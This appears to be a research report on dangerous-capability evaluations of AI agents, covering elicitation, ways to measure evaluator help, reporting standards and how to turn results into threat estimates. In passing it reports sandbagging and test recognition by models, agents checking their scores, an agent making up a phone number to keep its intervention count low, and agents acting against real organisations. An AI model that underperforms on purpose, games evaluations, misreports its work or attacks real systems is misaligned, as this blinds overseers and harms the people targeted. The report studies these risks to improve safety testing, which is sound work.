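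When the concern is people misusing a model, Redwood Research recommends comparing the evaluator's team with the attackers it stands in for. If 100 full-time contractors with more skill than a terrorist acting alone can't get dangerous help from the model, the terrorist probably can't either. But no team can match everyone who might work on a freely available model over the following years. Developers can repeat the test as methods improve, and if the model becomes dangerous, a developer that kept it on secure servers can respond, but one that published the weights can't take it back.

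A stronger team may not be enough to test a model that might cause harm on its own initiative, because the model might deliberately do badly in tests (sandbagging) and then behave differently in real use. One remedy Redwood Research considers is to test a version that the developer has trained to comply with every request. This should remove a general reluctance to do harmful tasks, but it may not remove sandbagging on a few important tests.

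The other remedy is to train the model directly on dangerous tasks. This works only if the model also holds back during training and the training penalises it for doing so. Suppose an evaluator has ten dangerous tasks, trains the model on five and tests it on the other five. If the model holds back only on a task about conspiring with other AI systems, and that task is in the test set, the training never corrects the behaviour. Training on human examples has another weakness, because a model's best methods may not be the ones people use. In one set of research tasks, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as people did.

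Redwood Research doubted that the models of the time could sandbag reliably, but later evidence makes that doubt a weaker basis for a safety claim. Kirgis and colleagues cite a test in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it should answer questions incorrectly on purpose. When evaluators at Apollo Research told GPT-5.5 that high scores might have consequences for it, the model still answered correctly, but OpenAI reports that in 52% of those samples it showed signs of recognising that the test was about its behaviour. Evaluators therefore can't assume that a model will fail to notice a test.

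The two kinds of danger therefore require different evidence. More tools and money can bring a test closer to what human attackers could achieve, but they don't show that the model was trying.

### Limits on internet access

Safety concerns now limit how much help some evaluators can give. After the July 2026 test in which agents with internet access acted against real people and organisations, AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that most testing had resumed by 1 October, with live monitoring, redesigned tests and tighter controls on internet access. AISI still allows internet access when evaluators can justify it, but turned it off for Zero Energy.

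A real attacker can download a missing tool, read the manual for unfamiliar software or look up a recently published flaw, but an agent without internet access can't. METR's guidelines treat an accidentally strict sandbox as a bug that the evaluator should fix. A deliberate restriction can also lower the score, but the evaluator has a good reason to keep it.

The two Astra models took control of Zero Energy's research systems without internet access, so the lack of access doesn't weaken the evidence that they can. It does make GPT-5.6 Sol's failures slightly harder to interpret, because that model might have found something useful online.

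Closing the network can also make a score more trustworthy. Some agents have found the secret strings for their challenges on public websites, and an offline agent can't do this.

Evaluators can replace some of what the agent loses by putting local copies of software libraries, manuals and lists of known flaws on the test network. But if they provide only the three tools and one manual that the attack requires, the agent learns a good deal about how to attack. A large general collection, such as the one in Kali Linux, reveals much less because the agent still has to choose. The collection also has to be up to date, or the agent will lack information that any attacker could find.

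### Strong elicitation without doing the task

The most useful safeguard is to improve the agent on tasks outside the test set. An evaluator can spend weeks on the prompts, tools and compaction, then freeze the harness before running the test set. An attacker could reuse improvements that help with unfamiliar targets. If the evaluator later finds a fault in the harness, the repair should apply to every task, not only the one that exposed it.

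The evaluator should keep raising the budget until the results level off or the cost exceeds what the actor in the threat model could pay. The evaluator should also limit feedback to what the target itself would reveal, such as an error message or a successful login.

When an agent gets stuck, the evaluator can repair whatever prevents it from seeing or acting, but should let the agent decide what to do next. In the web-server test, that means restoring the missing page of the scan. The agent can then see the version number, but still has to recognise that it matters.

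## Can the amount of help be measured?

Evaluators can often rank the help they give an agent without being able to say how much difference it makes. Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a way to measure this in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024). They wanted to estimate how likely an agent was to complete dangerous tasks at which it almost always failed, such as acquiring resources. If an agent's chance of success is 1 in 10,000, an evaluator who simply repeats the task needs 10,000 attempts on average to see one success.

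### Milestones

Phuong and colleagues split each task into stages, called milestones, that the agent has to pass in order. The evaluator starts the agent at the beginning of each stage, as if it had already completed the earlier ones, and records how often it completes that stage. Multiplying the success rates for the stages gives an estimate of the success rate for the whole task.

Suppose a task has four stages and the agent passes each one 10% of the time. It will complete the whole task once in 10,000 attempts on average, so 100 full attempts will almost certainly all fail. But 100 attempts at each stage will produce about ten successes per stage, which is enough for a rough estimate.

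In one of the original tests, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra failed all ten attempts at each of four stages. Ten failures don't prove that success is impossible. Phuong and colleagues started by assuming that every success rate from 0% to 100% was equally likely. Ten failures then give an average estimate of 1 in 12 for each stage, or about 1 in 21,000 for all four. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) gives the published upper bound as less than 1 in 2,700. Those models are long out of date, so these figures are useful only as an example of the method.

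### Expert help in bits

*Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) describes how an expert helped an agent when it could not pass a stage. At each step, the model generates several possible next actions, and the evaluator sorts them from most to least likely according to the model. The expert then picks the first one that seems to make progress. The further down the list the expert goes, the more help the agent receives.

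Help is measured in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Picking one of eight equally likely options takes three such questions, or 3 bits. The evaluator converts bits back into a probability by calculating 2^(−bits), which treats the expert's help as a substitute for a lucky guess.

Suppose an agent gets stuck at two steps while attacking the invented web server. At each step, only one of eight possible actions works, and the expert picks it. The expert has supplied 6 bits. An agent choosing at random would get both steps right in 1 of 64 attempts on average. Over 100 independent attempts, its chance of at least one success would be 1 − (63/64)^100, or about 79%, so an attacker who can try that many times might not need the expert.

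This calculation needs several assumptions:

- The agent is equally likely to choose any of the eight actions. If it already favours the right one half the time, its chance is 1 in 4.
- Only one action works at each step. If two do, the chance is 1 in 16.
- A wrong choice ends the attempt. An agent that notices its mistake and tries another action will do better.
- The agent never fails at any other step. If it gets through the rest of the attack only half the time, its chance over 100 attempts falls to about 54%.
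- The attempts are independent and the target stays the same.

*Intrinsic Stability Limits of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) uses the same kind of formula for artificial tasks in which, unlike in most real tasks, only one exact sequence of actions works and any error ends the attempt.

Phuong and colleagues used a different rule, in which the cost depends on the option's place in the list. Picking option i costs log₂(i(i + 1)) bits. The corresponding probabilities are 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, which add up to 1 for an endless list. In the web-server example, the result would depend heavily on where the right action appeared:

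| Place of the right action at both steps | Bits | Estimated chance per attempt | Chance over 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2.0 | 1 in 4 | Nearly 100% |
| Second | 5.2 | 1 in 36 | 94% |
| Third | 7.2 | 1 in 144 | 50% |
| Eighth | 12.3 | 1 in 5,184 | 2% |

### How accurate the estimates were

Højmark and colleagues tested both methods on ten tasks that agents could complete often enough for the true success rate to be measured directly. The agents used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o. For each task, the researchers ran 100 full attempts and 100 attempts at each milestone.

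The milestone method worked well when a full attempt counted as a success only if the agent passed every milestone in order. The measured success rate then fell within the estimate's 97.5% confidence interval for nine of the ten tasks. But when only the final answer counted, as it usually would in practice, the rate fell outside the interval for seven tasks, and the method consistently underestimated the success rate.

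| Task | Measured success rate | Milestone estimate | Expert-help estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following puzzles through a series of folders | 79% | 39% | 0.4% |
| Calculating quantities of a gas | 91% | 56% | 0.2% |
| Debugging a program and using its output | 40% | 36% | 5% |
| Repeatedly doubling a number | 96% | 95% | 0.4% |

Agents often found routes that the milestones didn't cover. In the folder task, 33 of the 100 full attempts reached the right final answer without passing every milestone. The researchers chose tasks for their natural order, so the error could be larger for a task like fixing a large program, where an agent can start in many places.

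A prepared starting point can also cause the opposite error. If a person writes the solution to the earlier stages, the agent may begin the next one with tidier files than it would have left for itself. The milestone method therefore includes some help from the environment.

The expert-help method was much worse. It underestimated success on all ten tasks, even though the researchers left failed expert-guided runs out of the average, which should have raised the estimates. The estimates also had little connection with the measured rates.

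The rule went wrong on the doubling task because it counts at least 1 bit per step, even when the expert accepts the model's first choice and nearly every option would have worked. Eight such steps add up to 8 bits, which implies a success rate of 1 in 256, or 0.4%, but the agent's actual rate was 96%.

Højmark and colleagues argue that no formula for converting bits into probabilities can fix this. An evaluator could pad an easy task with trivial steps, such as printing "hello world", until it had as many bits as a hard one, but the two tasks would still have very different success rates. A sound correction would compare how likely the model was to take each action with and without the expert's guidance.

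Both errors make a model look less capable than it is, which is the dangerous direction for a safety test. Højmark and colleagues suggested using methods from other sciences for estimating rare events, and researchers have since tried this on text that models write. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) takes more samples from promising half-finished texts, since an event with a probability of 1 in 100,000 may otherwise require about a million samples. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) scores such estimates with separate penalties for guessing too low and too high, which suits safety tests. Neither method needs an expert, but applying them to an agent would mean saving and copying the state of a whole network partway through an attack.

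### What a failed attempt erases

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues show that an attacker's chance of eventually succeeding depends on how much progress a failure destroys, so even an accurate estimate for one attempt isn't enough to determine it.

In a reanalysis of the Gemini test, which had 40 failures across four stages, a true success rate of 8.8% at every stage remained just plausible, because there would still have been about a 2.5% chance of all 40 attempts failing. An agent with that success rate and 100 attempts, each at a single stage, would have less than a 0.6% chance of completing the task if every failure sent it back to the beginning, but about a 98% chance if it kept each stage it had passed.

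The researchers calculated that the test could show, with 97.5% confidence, that the risk stays at or below 1% for up to 185 attempts if each failure erases all progress, but for only 10 if the agent keeps its progress.

These figures also assume that the agent does no better at any stage in real use than it did from the prepared starting point, whatever happened in earlier stages. This assumption can fail if several stages depend on the same piece of knowledge. Suppose an agent recalls a certain trick in 10% of attempts, and the trick gets it through both stages of a task. Testing the stages separately gives a 10% success rate for each. Multiplying these gives an estimate of 1% for the whole task, but the agent would complete it 10% of the time.

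### Why other help doesn't convert into bits

Help can be measured in bits when the evaluator can list the agent's options and estimate how likely it was to choose the right one without it. This measure doesn't work for permissions, tools or the absence of defenders.

In the Fudan test, for example, Pan and colleagues gave the agent a login made up of a six-digit ID and a six-digit secret. The price of a login is a better measure of this help than the number of bits, because a criminal would buy or steal a login rather than guess one, and someone who already had an account could supply it for nothing. Measured in bits, the login was an enormous amount of help, since the chance of guessing both numbers at random is one in a trillion, equivalent to about 40 bits.

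A tool can replace a long series of actions, as Incalmo did by turning a model's general instructions into exact commands. To measure that help in bits, an evaluator would have to know how likely the model was to write every necessary command correctly, including after its own mistakes. It is simpler to run the model without the tool and see how often it succeeds. The number of bits also grows each time the expert helps, whereas an attacker has to build a tool only once.

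The absence of defenders is the hardest kind of help to convert into bits, because defenders would have reacted to the agent. Suppose a security team would stop 63 of every 64 attacks. Leaving the team out might look like 6 bits of help, but an attacker couldn't count on the same odds for every attempt, because the team could respond to the first. The team might also remove the agent from every machine it had taken over, whereas an agent on an undefended test range can usually keep its progress after a mistake.

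### Adding hints one at a time

Another approach is to find the smallest hint with which the agent succeeds. Security benchmarks such as CyberGym have fixed levels of help, and other tests release hints gradually. In *InquiTree* (2026), a test of research agents, each invalid move triggers the next of four increasingly specific hints. In one game in *FlashAdventure* (2025), the agent gets a hint only after 100 steps without reaching a milestone.

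The *Kwai Keye-VL 1.5 Technical Report* (2025) describes using five levels of hints to train a model on hard problems. It treats the lowest level at which the model answered correctly as the minimum information the model needed. An evaluator could similarly report, for example, that an agent needs to know which component has a flaw but not how to exploit it. That finding is easier to compare with a threat model than a number of bits is, because a reader can ask whether the attacker would know which component has the flaw.

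The lowest level of help at which the agent succeeds can be misleading if the agent gets only one try at each level. Suppose the hints are useless and the agent has a 20% chance of success on every try. It would have a 59% chance of succeeding at one of the first four levels, and the evaluator might wrongly conclude that the hint at that level caused the success.

More information doesn't always help. *Hint Tuning* (2026) gave a model increasingly long parts of a worked solution. For 68–75% of the problems, the model sometimes failed with a longer part after succeeding with a shorter one. Evaluators therefore need to repeat the test at every level of help instead of stopping at the first success.

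The value of a hint also depends on the model. In *Memphis* (Ahmed and Khalil, 2026), agents managed two simulated workers in Cairo who had to buy parts and build as many desk lamps as possible. Some agents got a one-page note on where to buy parts and who could wire them. The note raised GPT-6.1 Sol's average from 1.0 lamp to 9.2, but Claude Opus 5.5's only from 2.2 to 4.6, so the note reversed their ranking.

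Ahmed and Khalil wrote the note partly to correct mistakes that Sol had made in earlier runs, so it may have suited Sol better. They also put all the advice on one page, so the experiment doesn't show which part was most useful. Releasing the shop addresses, the electrician's name and the warnings separately would have helped to show this.

### Removing one kind of help at a time

Hint levels measure only help given as information. Evaluators can use an ablation to measure almost any help that they can switch off. Zeng and colleagues did this by removing the prepared environment from SWE-bench.

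Removing one thing at a time can miss combined effects. Suppose the agent in the web-server test has both a hint about the login component and a specialised scanner that would find the flaw anyway:

| | With scanner | Without scanner |
|---|---|---|
| With hint | 80% | 75% |
| Without hint | 75% | 10% |

Removing either form of help alone lowers the success rate by only 5 percentage points, so an evaluator might conclude that neither matters much. But removing both lowers it by 70 points, which the evaluator can discover only by removing them together.

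Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, tested all 32 combinations of five harness features: planning, tools, memory, structured reasoning and self-review. On a question-answering test scored from 0 to 1, a small Llama model got 0.233 with tools alone and 0.177 with all five features. Compared with tools alone, adding structured reasoning lowered the score by 0.018 and adding self-review lowered it by 0.040, but adding both lowered it by only 0.013.

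Such effects may not carry over to other models. In single runs, self-review lowered the small model's score but raised a larger Llama model's score, and the combinations Liu tested with Claude Haiku 4.5 scored almost the same. Interactions are also not always large. For the small model, the separate effects of the five features, added together, explained about 92% of the variation among the 32 combinations.

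Testing every combination of features is expensive because each additional feature doubles the number of combinations. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168. At that price, 12 runs of each of the 32 combinations of five features would cost about $64,500, while 12 runs each of the full set-up and the five versions with one feature removed would cost about $12,100. With 12 runs of each version, an evaluator could detect only large effects. A four-in-five chance of detecting a fall in the success rate from 80% to 60% requires about 80 runs of each version.

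Evaluators can run fewer tests by reading the logs first. If the agent never opened the hint file in any run, they have little reason to test removing it. But Kirgis and colleagues warn against drawing causal conclusions from logs without an experiment. Agents that open the file may succeed more often only because they are more careful in general.

### Recording human interventions

Evaluators can rarely repeat a long, realistic test dozens of times, but they can still record when, why and how people intervened, as Kapoor and colleagues recommend.

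The iPhone app test needed five interventions. Kapoor and colleagues judged four unavoidable, either because Apple's rules required a person or because the harness had crashed. They acknowledge that blaming the crash on the infrastructure rather than the agent was a judgement call. A reader who disagrees can use a detailed record to count two avoidable interventions instead of one.

The number of interventions is a poor measure of how much help the agent received, because clicking a button and explaining how to solve the main problem each count as one. The log also omits help given before the run. Kapoor and colleagues spent about eight hours of staff time preparing the computer, accounts and logging, and corrected several problems during two practice runs.

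Counting interventions can also change what the agent does. The researchers told the agent they would judge it on avoidable requests for help. When Apple's form asked for a phone number, the agent invented one instead of asking the researchers, who think their instructions may have encouraged this. A low count can therefore mean the agent hid a problem rather than solved it.

### Choosing a method

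| Method | Main cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Milestones | Preparing a starting point for every stage | Other routes to the goal |
| Expert help in bits | An expert reviewing options at every step | How likely the agent was to choose correctly by itself |
| Hints added one at a time | Writing the hints and repeating every level | Help other than information |
| Ablation | Many more runs, especially for combinations | Help that nobody thought to remove |
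| Intervention log | A person monitoring the run | Help given beforehand and the size of each intervention |

Ablation is the best choice when the evaluator can do enough runs, because it measures the change in success directly and works for tools and defences as well as hints. When a single run takes days, an intervention log may be the only practical option. Milestones are useful for finding where an agent gets stuck, but an evaluator shouldn't treat the product of their success rates as an upper limit on risk.

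Some help can't be removed from the same test. If an evaluator takes the planted flaw out of the web server, the agent may have nothing left to exploit, and its failure wouldn't show how much the flaw had helped. The evaluator would instead have to test the agent on a set of real servers that nobody had deliberately weakened.

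## What should a report disclose about the test set-up?

Readers can judge how help affected a result only if the evaluator describes that help. The Fudan researchers complained that companies had not described even their harnesses in enough detail. The choice of harness can affect scores more than the choice of model. In a controlled comparison in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), changing the harness moved scores by 8.5 to 13.0 percentage points, while changing the model moved them by 2.5 to 5.0.

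Several organisations have published guidance on what evaluators should report. Most of it is about the harness, and much less of it covers the environment.

### What the voluntary guidance covers

In its May 2026 guidance on testing agents, OpenAI asks evaluators to report the claim, the tasks, the tested system (including its tools, harness and safeguards), the budget, the elicitation methods, and their checks for problems such as cheating and refusals. An evaluator could cover all six items without mentioning that the agent started inside the network or that nobody was defending the network. OpenAI also asks how closely the test matches the broader claim. A careful evaluator would mention these conditions there, but a hurried one could easily leave them out.

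The US government's draft guidance, NIST AI 800-2, which CAISI released in January 2026, also covers agents. It has sections on choosing tests, running them and reporting the results. According to Princeton University's comments on the draft, the first two practices are to define the objective and to select benchmarks that meet it. CAISI's announcement does not mention hints, permissions, starting access or defenders.

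The July 2026 guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science excludes agentic evaluations. It refers readers to the NIST draft and several other documents for advice on harnesses and sandboxes. Some of its recommendations still apply to agents, such as recording every change to the prompts, noting whether safeguards were on, and keeping full logs of what the model did in its environment.

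*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities. Developers should describe the threat model, the elicitation techniques and any active safeguards, and report results under alternative conditions, which would include a rerun without a hint. STREAM covers benchmarks, which in this field are mostly sets of questions, so its checklist has no items for starting access or missing defenders. McCaslin and colleagues think the standard would be fairly easy to extend to cybersecurity.

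The Agentic Benchmark Checklist, written for people who build tests of agents, covers task validity, outcome validity and benchmark reporting. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) answers the checklist for one benchmark. Under task validity, the developers say that each task runs in an environment built from a published result that people had already reproduced, and that the agent cannot reach the held-out test data. A reader can infer that the agent didn't have to get the software working. But the developers present the environment as evidence that the tasks are sound, not as help that limits what they can claim about the agent.

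Zhu and Cai come closer to covering the environment. Their minimum standard includes network access, login credentials, how the evaluator resets the environment and how often people intervene. It still has no item for the absence of defenders.

### The European rules

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) has more legal force. Signing it is voluntary, but the duties behind it, in Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, bind providers of the most advanced models whether or not they sign. CSET says regulators will assume that companies following the Code comply with the Act, while other companies will have to prove compliance another way. According to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, the rules become enforceable in 2026 for new models and in 2027 for existing ones.

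The Code requires a developer's elicitation to at least match what the misuse actors in its risk scenarios could do, and to match the tools and harnesses that ordinary users would have. This prevents a developer from giving an agent too little help, but not from giving it more help than any attacker would have.

Excessive help falls under a different requirement, external validity, meaning that the results are a reasonable guide to behaviour outside the test. The Code suggests that developers could show this by documenting the test environment and how it "diverges from the real-world context". A planted flaw or a missing security team would clearly count as a divergence. However, the Code gives such documentation only as an example, so a developer could try to show external validity in another way.

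The Code is more specific about model reports, which developers must give to the EU's AI Office. A report must explain how the developer ran and scored each relevant evaluation, how it elicited the model's abilities, and how scores compare across settings. It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation. The AI Office receives the report without redactions, unless national security law requires them. The public gets at most a summary, and the developer can leave out commercially sensitive information and anything that would weaken its safeguards.

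The fullest description of a test may therefore never become public. The EU Code also doesn't cover universities, nonprofits or government institutes that publish their own tests, so it would not have applied to the Fudan, Palisade or AISI results. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) uses California's transparency law for frontier AI, SB-53, as a secondary source after the Code.

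| Guidance | Binding? | Harness | Hints, permissions, starting access and missing defenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's guidance | No | Yes | Tool access only |
| NIST AI 800-2 | No, and still a draft | Agents are in scope | None named in the announcement |
| International Network's guidance | No | Agents are out of scope | None named |
| STREAM | No | Elicitation techniques | None named, but includes the threat model and ablations |
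| Agentic Benchmark Checklist | No | Through published code | Mainly unintended shortcuts |
| EU Code | Voluntary, but backed by binding duties | Yes | None named, but differences from the real world are relevant |

### How much reports disclose

Published research on agents often omits even basic details. *Toward Evidence-Based Agentic Software Engineering* (Baltes and Treude, 2026) examined 325 experiments with coding agents from 146 peer-reviewed papers.

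| Detail | Share of experiments that reported it |
|---|---|
| The version of every model | 73% |
| The tools the model could call | 24% |
| A full record of every attempt | 10% |
| Who answered the agent's requests | 8% |
| The exact version of every harness | 5% |
| When the experiments took place | 2% |

A report should state the harness version because harnesses change quickly. Baltes and Treude cite a comparison of 35 releases of one coding agent, all using the same model. Tokens per task rose from about 391,000 to almost 668,000, with no improvement in success.

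The true rates of disclosure may be somewhat higher, because Baltes and Treude read only the papers, not the code linked from them. They used AI models to extract the information. The figure for who answered the agent's requests is the least certain, since two models initially gave different answers in 62 of the 278 experiments that both had identified.

The papers that introduce benchmarks have similar gaps. In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) scored such papers from 0 to 1 on how much they disclosed. Eight papers on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38, compared with 0.66 for four on older non-agent benchmarks. None of the eight gave the cost of running the model or a permanent identifier for the exact copy of the test environment. Without that identifier, readers would not know if someone changed the installed software. This was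 a small pilot with a single auditor, and some of the scores were judgement calls.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), a much larger audit, covered about 102,000 published results. Of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure in those results, 96.5% lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test. Every record for agent benchmarks lacked the evaluation plan and the limits on the run. Developers disclosed less than outsiders did. Where both had reported on the same model and benchmark, developers filled in none of the basic settings, while outsiders filled in 16.6% on average. Much of the data came from leaderboards and shared databases, so a setting that appeared only in a paper's appendix may have counted as missing.

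Reports on dangerous capabilities have been more detailed. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) checked reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM's 23 criteria. At least one report fully met eight of the criteria, and at least one partly met another eight. But none gave full details of elicitation, and the reports described individual tests much less fully. The Gemini report met at most 5 of 19 applicable criteria for any one test, even counting those it only partly met. Reed and colleagues had chosen some of the most detailed reports available. All three reports came out before STREAM did, so later ones may be better.

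An easier test format can hide a difference between models. OpenAI tested o3 on laboratory problems in virology by asking it to choose a single correct answer, and it scored 59%, the same as the older o1. When the test's creators later used a harder format that required models to identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had disclosed its format, but readers also needed to know that it might have made the test too easy to tell the models apart.

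The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared eight developers' reports with the EU Code's requirements. It found no mention of elicitation methods from five of them: Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described some of their methods, though OpenAI listed several techniques without always specifying which tests it had used them in.

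Even a fairly detailed report can leave an important difference unexplained. Anthropic noted that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's, and *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* criticises it for not explaining why. The critic assumes that Anthropic's elicitation was worse, but allows that the company may have had a good reason.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) records that, for some of its cyber tests, Anthropic described the agent's attack machine and tools and the size of the simulated networks, which had 25 to 50 computers. These details help readers judge how hard the tests were, but readers would also need to know whether anyone was defending the networks.

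### Unclear help from people

Reports should also describe help from people. Suppose a company announces that its agents searched DNA databases and found a new enzyme system. Outside biologists then object that people must have guided the search more than the announcement suggests.

The company could truthfully reply that nobody told the agents what to find, but readers still wouldn't know how much people guided the search, for example by choosing the databases, setting the criteria or picking this system out from other candidates.

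*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) recommends that developers of AI scientists publish the prompts, tool calls and outputs needed to reconstruct a run, not just selected excerpts. This record would show what people told the agents during the search. It might not show what those people had decided beforehand, so the report should describe those decisions separately.

### A disclosure table

An evaluator can put most of this information in one table, with a row for each kind of help. Suppose an evaluator runs an easier version of the invented web-server test, in which the instruction also says the flaw is in the login component. Before the test, the evaluator writes down the claim that a criminal group with no inside access could use this agent to break into small companies' web servers. The agent succeeds in 30 of 50 attempts. All the results in this table are invented.

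| What the evaluator supplied | Why | Would the group have it? | Result without it | Claim that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An attack machine with a scanner | To save time | Yes, the tools are free | Not tested | The original claim |
| A hint that names the login component | To test the attack without the search | Not without searching for the flaw | 20 of 50 | The group could succeed, but less often |
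| A planted, publicly known flaw | To make sure there is a way in | Only if the company has not patched it | 2 of 50 on copies of ordinary servers | The group could break into servers with such a flaw |
| Blocking software switched off | To finish the attempts sooner | Only if the company has no such software | 5 of 50 | The group could break into servers without it |
| No security staff | To save money | Only if nobody is watching the server | Not tested | The group could break into unwatched servers |
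| A fresh copy after each failure | To keep attempts comparable | No | Not tested | The success rate applies to a first attempt |

Together, the rows support a much narrower claim than the original. The group could use the agent to break into a small company's server if the server has a known, unpatched flaw, no blocking software and nobody watching it. About 40% of first attempts would succeed.

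The third column depends on a specific description of the attacker. The EU Code gives a good example when it describes the attackers developers should protect their own systems against. They are comparable to ten experienced security professionals, with several months, up to €1 million and substantial equipment, but no existing access to the target. From this description, readers can see that a test that assumes the target is already compromised gives the attackers access they would not have. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, part of the Canadian government's advice, also asks evaluators to name the context that a result should inform.

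Shao and colleagues subtract an agent's score on a task without a shortcut from its score on the same task with the shortcut. In the cases they could compare, the difference was between 0.45 and 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. They studied accidental shortcuts, but the method also works for deliberate help and suits the fourth column. In the invented test, the hint added 20 percentage points.

Reports should give the number of attempts as well as the percentage. If the hint made no difference and the agent had a 50% chance of success on each attempt, two sets of 50 attempts would still differ by at least ten successes about 6% of the time. The rows cover each kind of help separately, so they can miss combined effects. The most useful extra test for these would leave out the hint and switch the blocking software back on.

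The last column gives journalists and policymakers a claim they can safely repeat. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) does something similar for harnesses by recording whether the model or the harness makes each important decision, such as when to retry or submit an answer. If the harness makes those decisions and the scoring is sound, the result supports a claim about the model and harness together, not about the model alone.

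### Objections to disclosure

One objection is that a detailed report could help criminals. They could use a harness that makes a model better at attacking networks, and a report on a biological test might reveal which step of making a weapon is hardest. McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving these details to an independent organisation, such as a government AI safety institute, instead of including them in the public report. The developer would then publish a statement from that organisation.

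*Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, from the industry group Frontier Model Forum, divides disclosure into three levels. The public would see the main findings and the study's limitations. Trusted organisations would also get full threat models and detailed methods. Access to private data and specific weaknesses in the model would be even more restricted.

Withholding dangerous details is sensible, but withholding the whole threat model would stop the public from judging whether a real attacker would have the same help. Most rows of a disclosure table can be public. For example, saying that the agent received a hint about the login component doesn't tell a criminal how to attack it. If even the kind of help is sensitive, the evaluator can state that a row is missing and ask an outside assessor to confirm whether a real attacker would have had that help.

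Companies also have commercial secrets, and publishing test questions can spoil a test because future models may train on them. Reed and colleagues point out that publishing one example question would give readers much of the benefit while the rest stay private. Outside assessors can check what the company doesn't publish. Under the EU Code, developers must normally bring in independent evaluators and give them adequate access, including to versions of the model with the fewest safeguards. The Code treats 20 working days as an appropriate minimum for most evaluations.

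Assessors are more useful to the public if they can publish their own conclusions. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, has published reports independently of the developers. Assessors should also say which parts of the set-up they checked. If they say only that the evaluation was sound, readers won't know whether, for instance, an expert helped the model past the hardest step.

Length is a more practical problem. Reuel and colleagues observe that people have often ignored documentation checklists, which take effort to complete and repeat information already in other reports. A readable report also couldn't explain every setting, since Baltes and Treude counted 185 in the documentation for Claude Code alone. But an evaluator can publish the harness version and settings file without explaining each setting. The table then needs to include only help that might change the claim,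 and even the complete STREAM template is only three pages long.

The most serious limitation is that evaluators can't list help they don't know about. AISI accidentally gave the agents on Zero Energy access to the internal network, and could report this only because it discovered the mistake. Publishing the logs lets other people look for such mistakes, but a few samples may miss them. If an agent used accidental help in one run out of ten, the five random samples that the EU Code requires would include such a run only 41% of the time. The AI Office can ask the developer for more samples, but the public has no such right.

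## How should a result obtained with help change an estimate of real-world threat?

A disclosure table shows which parts of a real attack the evaluator supplied or left out. To estimate the threat, an analyst has to account for those parts and judge how likely each one is outside the test.

### The attack as a chain

The analyst begins by writing the threat model as a chain of stages that all have to succeed, and marks each stage as tested, supplied by the evaluator or missing from the test. For every stage the test didn't cover, the analyst asks who could complete it and at what price. It might be the agent, the person using it, or someone who sells that service. The analyst then estimates the chance of each stage, given that the earlier ones have succeeded, and multiplies:

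P(attack) = P(stage 1) × P(stage 2, given stage 1) × P(stage 3, given stages 1 and 2) × …

A test provides only some of these terms. For example, UK AISI gave Mythos Preview access to the network, so the model's success rate is the chance of taking over the network given that access. The chance that an attacker could get that access is a separate term.

### A worked example

Suppose a criminal gang wants to use an agent to break into small companies, lock their files and demand a ransom. An evaluator tested the agent on a simulated company network with no security team, starting it inside the network with an employee's login. The agent took control in 20 of 50 attempts. The figures in this example are invented.

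| Stage | In the test | Who could do it, and the price | Chance, given the earlier stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get into the network | Supplied | The agent, for $20 a try, or a seller of stolen logins, for $2,000 | 5% with the agent, 80% with a bought login |
| Take control of it | Tested | The agent, for $150 a try | 40% |
| Finish before anyone stops the attack | Missing | The agent | 25% |
| Collect a ransom | Missing | The gang | 30% |

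If the agent has to get in by itself, the chance of a paid ransom is 0.05 × 0.40 × 0.25 × 0.30, or 0.15% per company. An analyst who forgot that the evaluator had supplied the login would leave out the 0.05 and get 3%, which is 20 times too high. But if the gang buys its logins, the chance is 2.4%, so the supplied login hardly affects the estimate. Some brokers do steal logins and sell them to other criminals, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) devotes one of its risk models to them.

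The 25% is the least certain figure in the table, because the test had no security team. If the true chance could be anywhere from 1% to 50%, the final estimate could vary fiftyfold. The tested stage is much less uncertain, since 20 successes in 50 attempts give a 95% confidence interval of about 26% to 55%. A smaller test with defenders would therefore improve the final estimate more than additional runs of the same test, which would improve it very little.

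### Stages that affect one another

Each probability in the formula has to describe attacks that got through the earlier stages, so the formula doesn't assume that the stages are independent. A test that supplies the first stage may not measure such attacks, because it may put the agent inside networks that the agent could never have entered.

Suppose half of the companies have weak security and half have strong security:

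| Stage | Weak security | Strong security | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get in | 9% | 1% | 5% |
| Take control | 70% | 10% | 40% |
| Finish in time | 45% | 5% | 25% |
| All three | 2.8% | 0.005% | 1.4% |

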